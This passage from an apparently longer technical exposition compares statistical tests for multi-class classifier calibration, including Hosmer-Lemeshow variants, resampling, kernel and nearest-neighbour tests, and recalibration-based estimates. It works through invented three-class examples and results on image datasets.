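The calibration errors for the three classes are 0.1873, 0.147 and 0.2017, with an average of 0.1787. The statistic is about 21. The two measures weight the same gaps differently. The lowest bins for classes 2 and 3 account for 40 per cent of the calibration error but 75 per cent of the statistic, because their expected counts are small. The fourth bin for class 1, with an expected count of 5.4 and an observed count of two, accounts for 21 per cent of the calibration error and 10 per cent of the statistic.

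Dividing by the expected count makes sense in a test because a gap of three cases is more surprising when the expected count is 1 than when it is 50. But the unweighted gaps are easier to interpret as a description of how wrong the probabilities are, and a few stray cases can't dominate them.

But the classwise error has no fixed scale either. The absolute gaps can't add up to more than 2n, so the error can't exceed 2/K. For the overconfident classifier with 1,000 classes, which gives its top class a probability of 0.9 and is right 80 per cent of the time, equal-width bins give a classwise error of about 0.0002. The confidence version, which compares only the top probability with the accuracy, gives 0.1. A reader who saw only the smaller number would probably think the classifier was almost perfectly calibrated.

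Chance can also produce a positive error in calibrated predictions, and the size of that error depends on the model. A calibrated model that always gives 0.5 to each of two equally common classes has an error of 0.04 on average in samples of 100 cases, while a model that is always certain and always right has an error of zero. Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore object to ranking classifiers by their raw errors, since the classifier with the smaller error may be the one whose error is too large to attribute to chance.

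### Drawing new labels from the predictions

They propose comparing the measure with the values it would take if the predictions were correct. The resampling test that Silva Filho and colleagues ran on the 30 cases is the simplest form of this comparison. It keeps the predictions and bins fixed and redraws only the classes, and the p-value is the share of recalculated values that are at least as large as the real one. About 16 of the 1,000 sets of drawn classes gave a classwise error above 0.1787, so the p-value was 0.016. With 1,000 draws, a p-value of this size has a standard error of 0.004, so there is little doubt that it is below 0.05. Because the bins are so small, most of the resampled errors are also well above zero, which makes the error of 0.1787 less extreme than it seems.

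With resampling, the scale of the statistic no longer matters. A formula that makes the statistic 100 times too small does the same to every resampled value, so the p-value stays the same. The formulas with proportions and counts therefore give identical p-values when the bins are equally filled. If the bins differ in size, the formula with proportions gives extra weight to small bins and is a different statistic, but the test is still valid.

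The procedure also allows for overlapping bins, uneven predictions and tiny expected counts, because all of these are present in the resampled data too. It doesn't make the statistic better at finding errors, though. In the example with 1,000 classes, the rate of false rejections would be correct, but stray images would still obscure much of the evidence. The procedure requires only modest computation, since the analyst sorts the cases only once for each class, and 1,000 repetitions for 50,000 images require 50 million random draws.

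The original version by Vaicenavicius and colleagues also resamples the predictions before drawing classes. It does so with replacement, so some predictions appear several times and others not at all. Statisticians call this consistency resampling. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, distinguishes it from the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples each prediction together with its real outcome. The ordinary bootstrap shows how uncertain the estimated error is, but not how large the error would be for a calibrated model.

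The extra step can distort the test's results. When Widmann and colleagues tried consistency resampling on 10,000 simulated datasets, each with 250 calibrated predictions for ten classes, it rejected calibration too often. The p-values became less reliable as the number of classes grew. The researchers measured the error in joint calibration, which requires bins for whole lists of probabilities, so many bins would have held very few cases. Drawing predictions with replacement probably added to the problem by putting copies of the same prediction in one bin, where their chance errors partly cancelled. The resampled errors would then be too small, making the real one look too large. Keeping the predictions fixed avoids this duplication. The problem should also be less severe with classwise bins, which usually hold more cases.

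Vaicenavicius and colleagues applied their test to LeNet, a small neural network, as it learned to recognise handwritten digits. They trained it five times from different starting points. The versions with the best log-likelihood, a common measure of the overall quality of predicted probabilities, quite consistently failed the test. This is possible because the log-likelihood also depends on how well the network tells the classes apart.

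### A separate test for each class

The analyst can test each class on its own instead of adding up the results for all classes. The outcome becomes "class k or not", and the ordinary two-class test applies, with G degrees of freedom on held-out data. A rejection then identifies the miscalibrated class.

Without a correction, about 50 of 1,000 class-by-class tests will reject a calibrated classifier by chance at the 5 per cent level. With K classes, the Bonferroni correction compares each p-value with 0.05/K. The Holm correction compares the p-values, from smallest to largest, with 0.05/K, 0.05/(K − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. For three classes with p-values of 0.004, 0.012 and 0.03, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.017, so only two classes fail. Holm's thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three fail. Both corrections work even when the tests depend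 on each other, as they do here because they all use the same cases.

Which approach has more power depends on how the miscalibration is distributed across the classes. With ten classes, ten bins and large expected counts, if nearly all the miscalibration is in one class, it must raise that class's statistic by about 25 on average for the Bonferroni test to detect it 80 per cent of the time. A test of the sum needs an increase of about 39. If an increase of 39 is spread evenly over the ten classes, the test of the sum still detects the miscalibration 80 per cent of the time, but the separate tests do so less than 40 per cent of the time.

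With many classes, the corrections require very small p-values, for which the chi-squared approximation is least reliable. For 1,000 classes, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.00005, or a statistic above 37.3 with ten degrees of freedom. In the example with 50,000 images, a single image in one of the five emptiest bins is enough to push a class's statistic above 37.3, and about 30 classes would fail even though the classifier is calibrated. Resampling would fix this, but each class would need at least 20,000 draws to reach such a small p-value.

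### Ensembles of neural networks

Mortier and colleagues needed a calibration test for ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. A deep ensemble consists of neural networks trained from different random starting points. Dropout produces a similar set of predictions from a single network by switching off randomly chosen units for each prediction.

One calibration test for ensembles counts an ensemble as calibrated if at least one weighted average of its members is calibrated. There are infinitely many weighted averages, so a Bonferroni or Holm correction is impossible. The test instead searches for the weights that give the smallest calibration error. It then compares this error with the errors of randomly chosen weighted averages when the outcomes are drawn from those averages.

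They first tried several measures on simulated ensembles, with 100 cases and ten classes per dataset. The class-by-class statistic's false rejection rate was rarely too high, but the statistic had little power when the true probabilities lay toward the corner closest to the ensemble, where one class is nearly certain. The expected calibration errors did better. Most of the simulated predictions gave nearly all the probability to a few classes, so tiny expected counts may explain the difference.

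They therefore used the expected calibration errors for real data. Their six datasets had between 10 and 3,485 classes. With two network designs for each of the four image datasets and one for each of the other two, there were ten combinations. The table shows how many of the ten the test rejected.

| Classifier | Confidence calibration rejected | Classwise calibration rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 9 | 9 |
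| Dropout network, 10% of units off | 6 | 10 |
| Dropout network, 60% of units off | 2 | 9 |
| Deep ensemble | 1 | 6 |

Deep ensembles did best, but they failed the classwise test more than half the time. Passing is also a weak result, because it requires only that some weighted average of the members' predictions pass, and users normally take the plain average. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the plain average of one deep ensemble had a confidence error of 0.168. Using the weights from the test reduced this to 0.015 but lowered the accuracy from 83 to 76 per cent. The deep ensemble also passed both tests on a dataset of bacterial DNA with 2,659 classes, but only 1,136 cases were available for testing.

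*A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, found that the earlier test rejects too rarely, which is another reason to doubt the passes. The earlier test used the same data to choose the weights and to test calibration, which makes the smallest error look smaller than it is. Its method of drawing random weights also favoured averages near the middle of the ensemble.

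Their new test learns the weights on separate data and lets them vary from one input to another. In simulations with 400 test cases, its false rejection rate was much closer to the chosen level. The test rejected more often on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, than on CIFAR-10, and dropout networks again did worse than deep ensembles. The results differed considerably between measures of calibration error, even though resampling had put all of them on the same scale of p-values.

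## What the multi-class statistics can and cannot detect

The single-grouping statistic of Fagerland and colleagues sorts the cases by one reference class. This statistic and the class-by-class statistic can each detect errors that the other misses, and some errors escape both. Three invented classifiers, A, B and C, show this. Each has three classes and makes only a few distinct predictions. The examples assume that the data are held out and that cases with tied predictions stay in the same bin. Apart from chance, a bin then shows a gap only if its average prediction differs from its average true frequency.

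### An error that depends on the reference class

Classifier A predicts (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) for half of its cases and (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) for the other half. The true frequencies are (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) for all cases.

With class 1 as the reference, every case has the same value, 0.4, so sorting doesn't separate the two predictions. Their average is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), exactly the truth, and the single-grouping statistic shows no misfit. (If software scatters the tied cases at random over ten bins, chance differences in the mix raise the rejection rate to about 12 per cent, but it stays there however large the sample.)

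Sorting by class 2 separates the two predictions. Suppose each prediction occurs 100 times. Among the cases with a predicted probability of 0.5 for class 2, the expected count is 50 and about 30 belong to the class, which adds 20²/50 = 8 to the statistic. Among the cases with 0.1, the expected count is 10 and again about 30 belong, which adds 20²/10 = 40. Class 3 adds 40 in the first group and 8 in the second. The total is 96 with either the class-by-class statistic or a single grouping by class 2. Calibrated predictions would give an average of 4 or less.

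### Errors that cancel within each class

Classifiers B and C both predict the six orderings of (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) equally often. The table gives the true frequencies for each.

| Prediction | Truth for classifier B | Truth for classifier C |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | (0.15, 0.25, 0.6) |
| (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | (0.1, 0.65, 0.25) | (0.05, 0.65, 0.3) |
| (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | (0.25, 0.15, 0.6) |
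| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.55, 0.15) | (0.35, 0.55, 0.1) |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.55, 0.1, 0.35) | (0.65, 0.05, 0.3) |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.65, 0.3, 0.05) | (0.55, 0.35, 0.1) |

Classifier B is calibrated for each class separately. In the two rows that predict 0.6 for class 1, the true frequencies are 0.55 and 0.65, which average 0.6. In the two rows that predict 0.6 for class 2, they are 0.65 and 0.55. For class 3, the true frequencies are 0.25 and 0.35 in the rows that predict 0.3, and 0.15 and 0.05 in the rows that predict 0.1. All the other predictions match the true frequencies without averaging. The class-by-class statistic therefore cannot detect these row-level errors, however many cases the analyst collects.

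A single grouping by class 1 puts different pairs of numbers together:

| Predicted probability of class 1 | Class 2: predicted | Class 2: true | Class 3: predicted | Class 3: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.475 | 0.45 | 0.425 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.325 | 0.35 | 0.375 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.20 | 0.200 |

The gaps in the first two rows are real but small, so the test needs roughly 6,500 cases to detect them 80 per cent of the time. Its power does grow with the sample size. Sorting by class 2 or class 3 also reveals a misfit.

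Neither statistic detects classifier C's errors. The true probabilities equal the prediction plus (0.05, −0.05, 0) in three rows and the prediction minus the same vector in the other three. For any class, each predicted value, such as 0.3 for class 2, appears in two rows that differ only in that the other two predicted probabilities are swapped. The vector is added in one row of each pair and subtracted in the other, so the average prediction in every bin is correct for all three classes, whichever class the analyst sorts by.

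Even so, all six of C's predictions are wrong. Among cases with the prediction (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), class 1 occurs 1.5 times as often as predicted. Because there are only six predictions, Pearson's original test can be used with one bin for each. On held-out data, the test has 12 degrees of freedom and would detect the error 80 per cent of the time with about 700 cases.

### The hypotheses behind the two statistics

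If the bins are narrow and the sample is large, the single-grouping test with class 1 as the reference checks whether

$$P(Y=k \mid f_1(X)=s) = E[f_k(X) \mid f_1(X)=s] \quad \text{for every class } k \text{ and every } s.$$

For k = 1 this means that class 1 is calibrated. For the other classes it means only that their predictions are right on average among cases with the same probability of class 1. The class-by-class test checks classwise calibration. With three or more classes, neither condition implies the other: classifier A satisfies only the first, and classifier B only the second. Joint calibration implies both, but classifier C satisfies both without being jointly calibrated.

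Mortier and colleagues write that the Hosmer-Lemeshow test "can only be used to assess classwise calibration". That is true of the class-by-class version they define, but not of the version by Fagerland and colleagues. When the latter rejects a model, the analyst can conclude that joint calibration fails, but not that any single class is miscalibrated. When it does not reject a model, as with classifier A, the predicted probabilities for all the classes except the reference may still be badly wrong.

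The claim also leaves out a use of the two-class test. The test checks confidence calibration if p is the highest predicted probability for each case and the outcome is 1 when that class is correct and 0 when it is not. On held-out data the statistic has G degrees of freedom. The argument for G − 2 doesn't carry over to the data used for fitting, because the fitting equations restrict the errors of each class, not the errors of whichever class came top. Classifier A fails because its highest probability is always 0.5 but its top class is right only 30 per cent of the time. For B and C the highest probability is always 0.6 and the top class is right 60 per cent of the time, so both are confidence-calibrated.

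| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single grouping by class 1 | misses | detects | misses |
| Single grouping by class 2 | detects | detects | misses |
| Class by class | detects | misses | misses |
| Top class right or wrong | detects | misses | misses |

The last two rows agree here, but they needn't. Silva Filho and colleagues give an example with 40 cases in four groups of ten:

| Prediction | Cases in classes 1, 2 and 3 |
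|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 4, 2, 4 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 3, 4, 3 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0.0) | 5, 5, 0 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 2, 7, 1 |

Each class is calibrated. For instance, 20 cases have a predicted probability of 0.4 for class 1, and eight of them belong to it. But the highest probability is 0.4 only in the first two groups, where the top class is correct for seven cases out of 20, or 35 per cent. The third group offsets the shortfall for class 1, because five of its cases belong to class 1 although class 2 has the highest probability there.

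### Merging classes

Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, point out another weakness of classwise calibration. Someone who wants to know whether a photograph shows an animal would naturally add the probabilities of "cat" and "dog". Even if each is calibrated, the sum may not be. With three classes this can't happen, because the sum of two probabilities is 1 minus the third. With four it can, as these equally common predictions show:

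| Prediction (cat, dog, horse cart, car) | Truth | Cat or dog: predicted | Cat or dog: true |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| (0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.15, 0.35, 0.35, 0.15) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| (0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.35, 0.15, 0.15, 0.35) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.8 | 0.9 |

All four classes are calibrated, and a single grouping by the predicted probability of any one class also detects no miscalibration. But the predicted probability of an animal is wrong by ten percentage points in every prediction.

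An analyst who knows which grouping of the classes matters can sum the predicted probabilities within a group and apply the ordinary Hosmer-Lemeshow test, because the sum is a two-class prediction. Testing every grouping is harder, since there are 511 ways to divide ten classes into two groups.

### Why binning whole predictions fails

Giving each distinct prediction its own bin would reveal the errors of classifier C, but real classifiers seldom repeat a prediction exactly, so the bins must cover regions of similar predictions. The number of regions grows rapidly with K. If every probability is a multiple of 0.1, there are 66 possible predictions for three classes, 92,378 for ten and about 43 trillion for a hundred. Even with ten classes, a test set of 10,000 images would leave most bins empty.

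Bins can also depend on the data. Widmann and colleagues tried a scheme that repeatedly splits the cases in two at the median predicted probability for the class whose predictions vary most, stopping before any bin has fewer than five cases. This avoids empty bins, but it can make at most 50 bins from 250 cases. With ten classes, each of those bins must pool quite different predictions, whose errors may cancel.

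Gopalan and colleagues prove that, for any method, telling a jointly calibrated classifier from one that is far from calibrated can take a number of cases that grows exponentially with K. Their proof compares two scenarios in which the classifier draws its predictions from a very large set of lists that all differ substantially from one another. In the calibrated scenario, each case's class is drawn at random from its prediction. In the other, the class is drawn only the first time a prediction appears, and every later case with the same prediction gets the same class. The second classifier is badly miscalibrated because the outcome for a given prediction never varies. But until some prediction appears twice, the data from the two scenarios can't be told apart. By the birthday paradox, a repeat becomes likely only once the number of cases is about the square root of the number of possible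 predictions. With a trillion possible predictions, that takes about a million cases.

This is a worst case, in which the error at one prediction is unrelated to the error at any other. Practical tests of joint calibration assume that similar predictions tend to have similar errors. Gopalan and colleagues instead weaken the requirement to "projected smooth calibration", which ensures that the summed probability of every group of classes is approximately calibrated. For a fixed tolerance, the number of cases needed to check it grows only polynomially with K.

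### The kernel test

Widmann and colleagues compare cases in pairs instead of pooling them. Let y_ic be 1 if case i belongs to class c and 0 if it doesn't. For each pair of cases i and j, compute

$$h_{ij}=k(p_i,p_j)\sum_{c=1}^{K}(y_{ic}-p_{ic})(y_{jc}-p_{jc}), \qquad k(p_i,p_j)=e^{-d(p_i,p_j)/\nu}.$$

The sum is positive when the two predictions err in the same direction. The kernel k is a weight that equals 1 for identical predictions and falls towards 0 as the distance d between them grows. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of probabilities. The bandwidth ν sets how fast the weight falls. The test statistic is the average of h over all pairs.

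Suppose two cases both have the prediction (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). If both belong to class 1, their errors are both (0.9, −0.3, −0.6), and h = 0.81 + 0.09 + 0.36 = 1.26. If one belongs to class 1 and the other to class 3, h = −0.24. When the predictions are jointly calibrated, h averages zero for every pair, whatever the kernel. When they aren't, cases with similar predictions tend to have errors in the same direction, and the average is positive. Binning works similarly but more crudely, giving a pair a weight of 1 if both cases are in the same bin and 0 otherwise.

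Widmann and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of kernels they call universal, the true average is zero only if the classifier is jointly calibrated. The exponential kernel above belongs to this family, so with enough data the test detects even the errors of classifier C.

They offer three ways to get a p-value:

- A bound that holds for any classifier and any sample size. It is very loose. With 250 cases, the average of h would have to reach about 0.44 for the bound to fall to 0.05, and h can never exceed 2.
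- A normal approximation. This uses only separate pairs (the first case with the second, the third with the fourth and so on), so that the values of h are independent. The analyst divides their average by its standard error.
- A bootstrap for the average over all pairs. When the classifier is calibrated, this average behaves like a weighted sum of chi-squared variables whose weights depend on the predictions, so no standard table applies, and resampling has to approximate the distribution.

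They tried all three on the simulated ten-class data that had exposed the problem with consistency resampling, and on two miscalibrated versions of it. One version replaced half of the outcomes with class 1. In the other, all ten classes were equally likely whatever the prediction. For correct predictions, the normal approximation and the bootstrap rejected about as often as they should. The bootstrap test over all pairs was the most powerful, and the bound had little power. Both miscalibrations are gross, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test detects subtle ones.

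The gap between the versions was just as wide on real classifiers. Widmann and colleagues tested several well-known image-recognition networks on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. With all pairs, the p-value was zero for every network. With separate pairs, it ranged from about 0.18 to 0.91, so no network failed the test. Most of the bounds were between 0.99 and 1. Both versions were applied to the same networks and images, but the one with separate pairs uses 5,000 pairs and the one with all pairs uses nearly 50 million.

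Using every pair makes computing time grow with the square of the number of cases. A thousand cases with a thousand classes took about 0.1 seconds, but the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet form 1.25 billion pairs, and a bootstrap would add further computation.

The result also depends on the kernel, and Widmann and colleagues leave the choice of kernel to future research. They set ν to the median distance between predictions, a common rule of thumb. For classifier C, the true average of h works out as

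$$\frac{0.005}{6}\left(1-e^{-0.2/\nu}\right)\left(1-e^{-0.3/\nu}\right).$$

This is positive for every ν, as the theorem states, but it shrinks as ν grows, because a wide kernel also compares predictions whose errors have opposite signs. With ν set to the median distance, which is 0.5 here, the product of the two brackets is only 0.15. Allowing for the change in noise, the test then needs roughly nine times as many cases as it would with a very small ν. A very small ν works well for a classifier with six distinct predictions, but if all the predictions differ, hardly any pairs have a noticeable weight.

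Widmann, Zachariah and Lindsten (2022), in *Calibration tests beyond classification*, later rewrote the method with simpler kernels and extended it to continuous outcomes.

### Comparing only neighbours

A faster approach compares each case only with those whose predictions are closest. In *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors*, Chatterjee, Niu and Bhattacharya (2024) draw an artificial class for each case from its predicted probabilities. If the classifier is jointly calibrated, the real and artificial classes have the same distribution at every prediction, and the test measures differences between them among neighbouring cases. Its running time grows almost in proportion to the number of cases, and its statistic is approximately normal, so it needs no bootstrap. On simulated classifiers it had about as much power as the kernel test. It also rejected the calibration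 of a neural network trained on CIFAR-10, and its result changed clearly after recalibration.

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, simplify the idea further for two classes. They sort the cases by p, multiply each prediction error by the next one in the list, and average the products. With r_i = y_i − p_i after sorting, the test statistic is

$$Z=\frac{\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} r_i\,r_{i+1}}{\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i^2(1-p_i)^2}},$$

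which approximately follows the standard normal distribution when the predictions are calibrated. The analyst chooses neither bins nor a bandwidth. In simulations, its power was comparable to that of the kernel test over all pairs, and it ran orders of magnitude faster.

Whether the neighbour test beats ten bins depends heavily on the shape of the error. In one of Chatterjee and Barber's examples, the predictions are spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8, and the true frequency alternates between 20 points above the prediction and 20 points below it, for 25 full cycles. Ten equal bins average this error down to four points. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test would need more than 2,000 cases to detect it 80 per cent of the time, and the neighbour test only around 400. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test does better when the error is small and steady. For a one-point error at p = 0.3, it would need about 34,000 cases,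 while the neighbour test would need about 27 million by the formula for Z. The neighbour test multiplies errors two at a time, which pools too few cases for a one-point error to stand out easily from the noise. Real calibration curves are usually smooth, so this is a serious drawback for anyone looking for small errors.

Like the ordinary Hosmer-Lemeshow test, the neighbour test can check each of several classes separately or the top class alone, and it misses the same kinds of error. Chatterjee and Barber leave open how to extend the test to whole lists of probabilities, because such lists have no natural sorting order.

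### Recalibrating as a test

Another way to look for miscalibration is to try to correct it. *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions* (2026) adjusts the predicted log odds linearly and uses a likelihood-ratio test to check whether the adjusted predictions fit the outcomes better than the originals. The method needs only predictions and outcomes, and the adjustment is easy to interpret. But a linear adjustment can correct only certain patterns of error. Classifier C's errors average zero at every value of every class's probability, so they are uncorrelated with all the log odds. No linear adjustment improves its predictions, so the test would miss its errors.

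Berta, Braun and colleagues (*V-ECE*, 2026) use a more flexible correction, based on decision trees, to estimate the size of the joint calibration error. They fit it to four fifths of the cases and use it to guess, for each remaining case and each class, whether the predicted probability is too low or too high. The score is the outcome minus the prediction, y − p, if the guess is "too low", and p − y if it is "too high". They add up the scores over the classes, average them over the cases, and repeat the procedure until each fifth has been held out once.

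If all the guesses are right, the average estimate equals the total absolute error, which is 0.1 for classifier C. Wrong guesses can only lower the average. If the predictions are jointly calibrated, the average is zero whatever the guesses are, because the guesses don't depend on the outcomes used to score them. The estimate therefore exceeds the true error only by chance, whereas most binned estimates tend to be too high.

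Berta and colleagues checked this on 168 classifiers with between three and 26 classes, using artificial outcomes so that they knew the true error. Their estimate typically recovered about 72 per cent of the true error and overestimated it in at most 10 per cent of the trials. An older kernel-based method overestimated it in 99 per cent. V-ECE doesn't provide a p-value, but unlike the test statistics, it gives the size of the error in units of probability.
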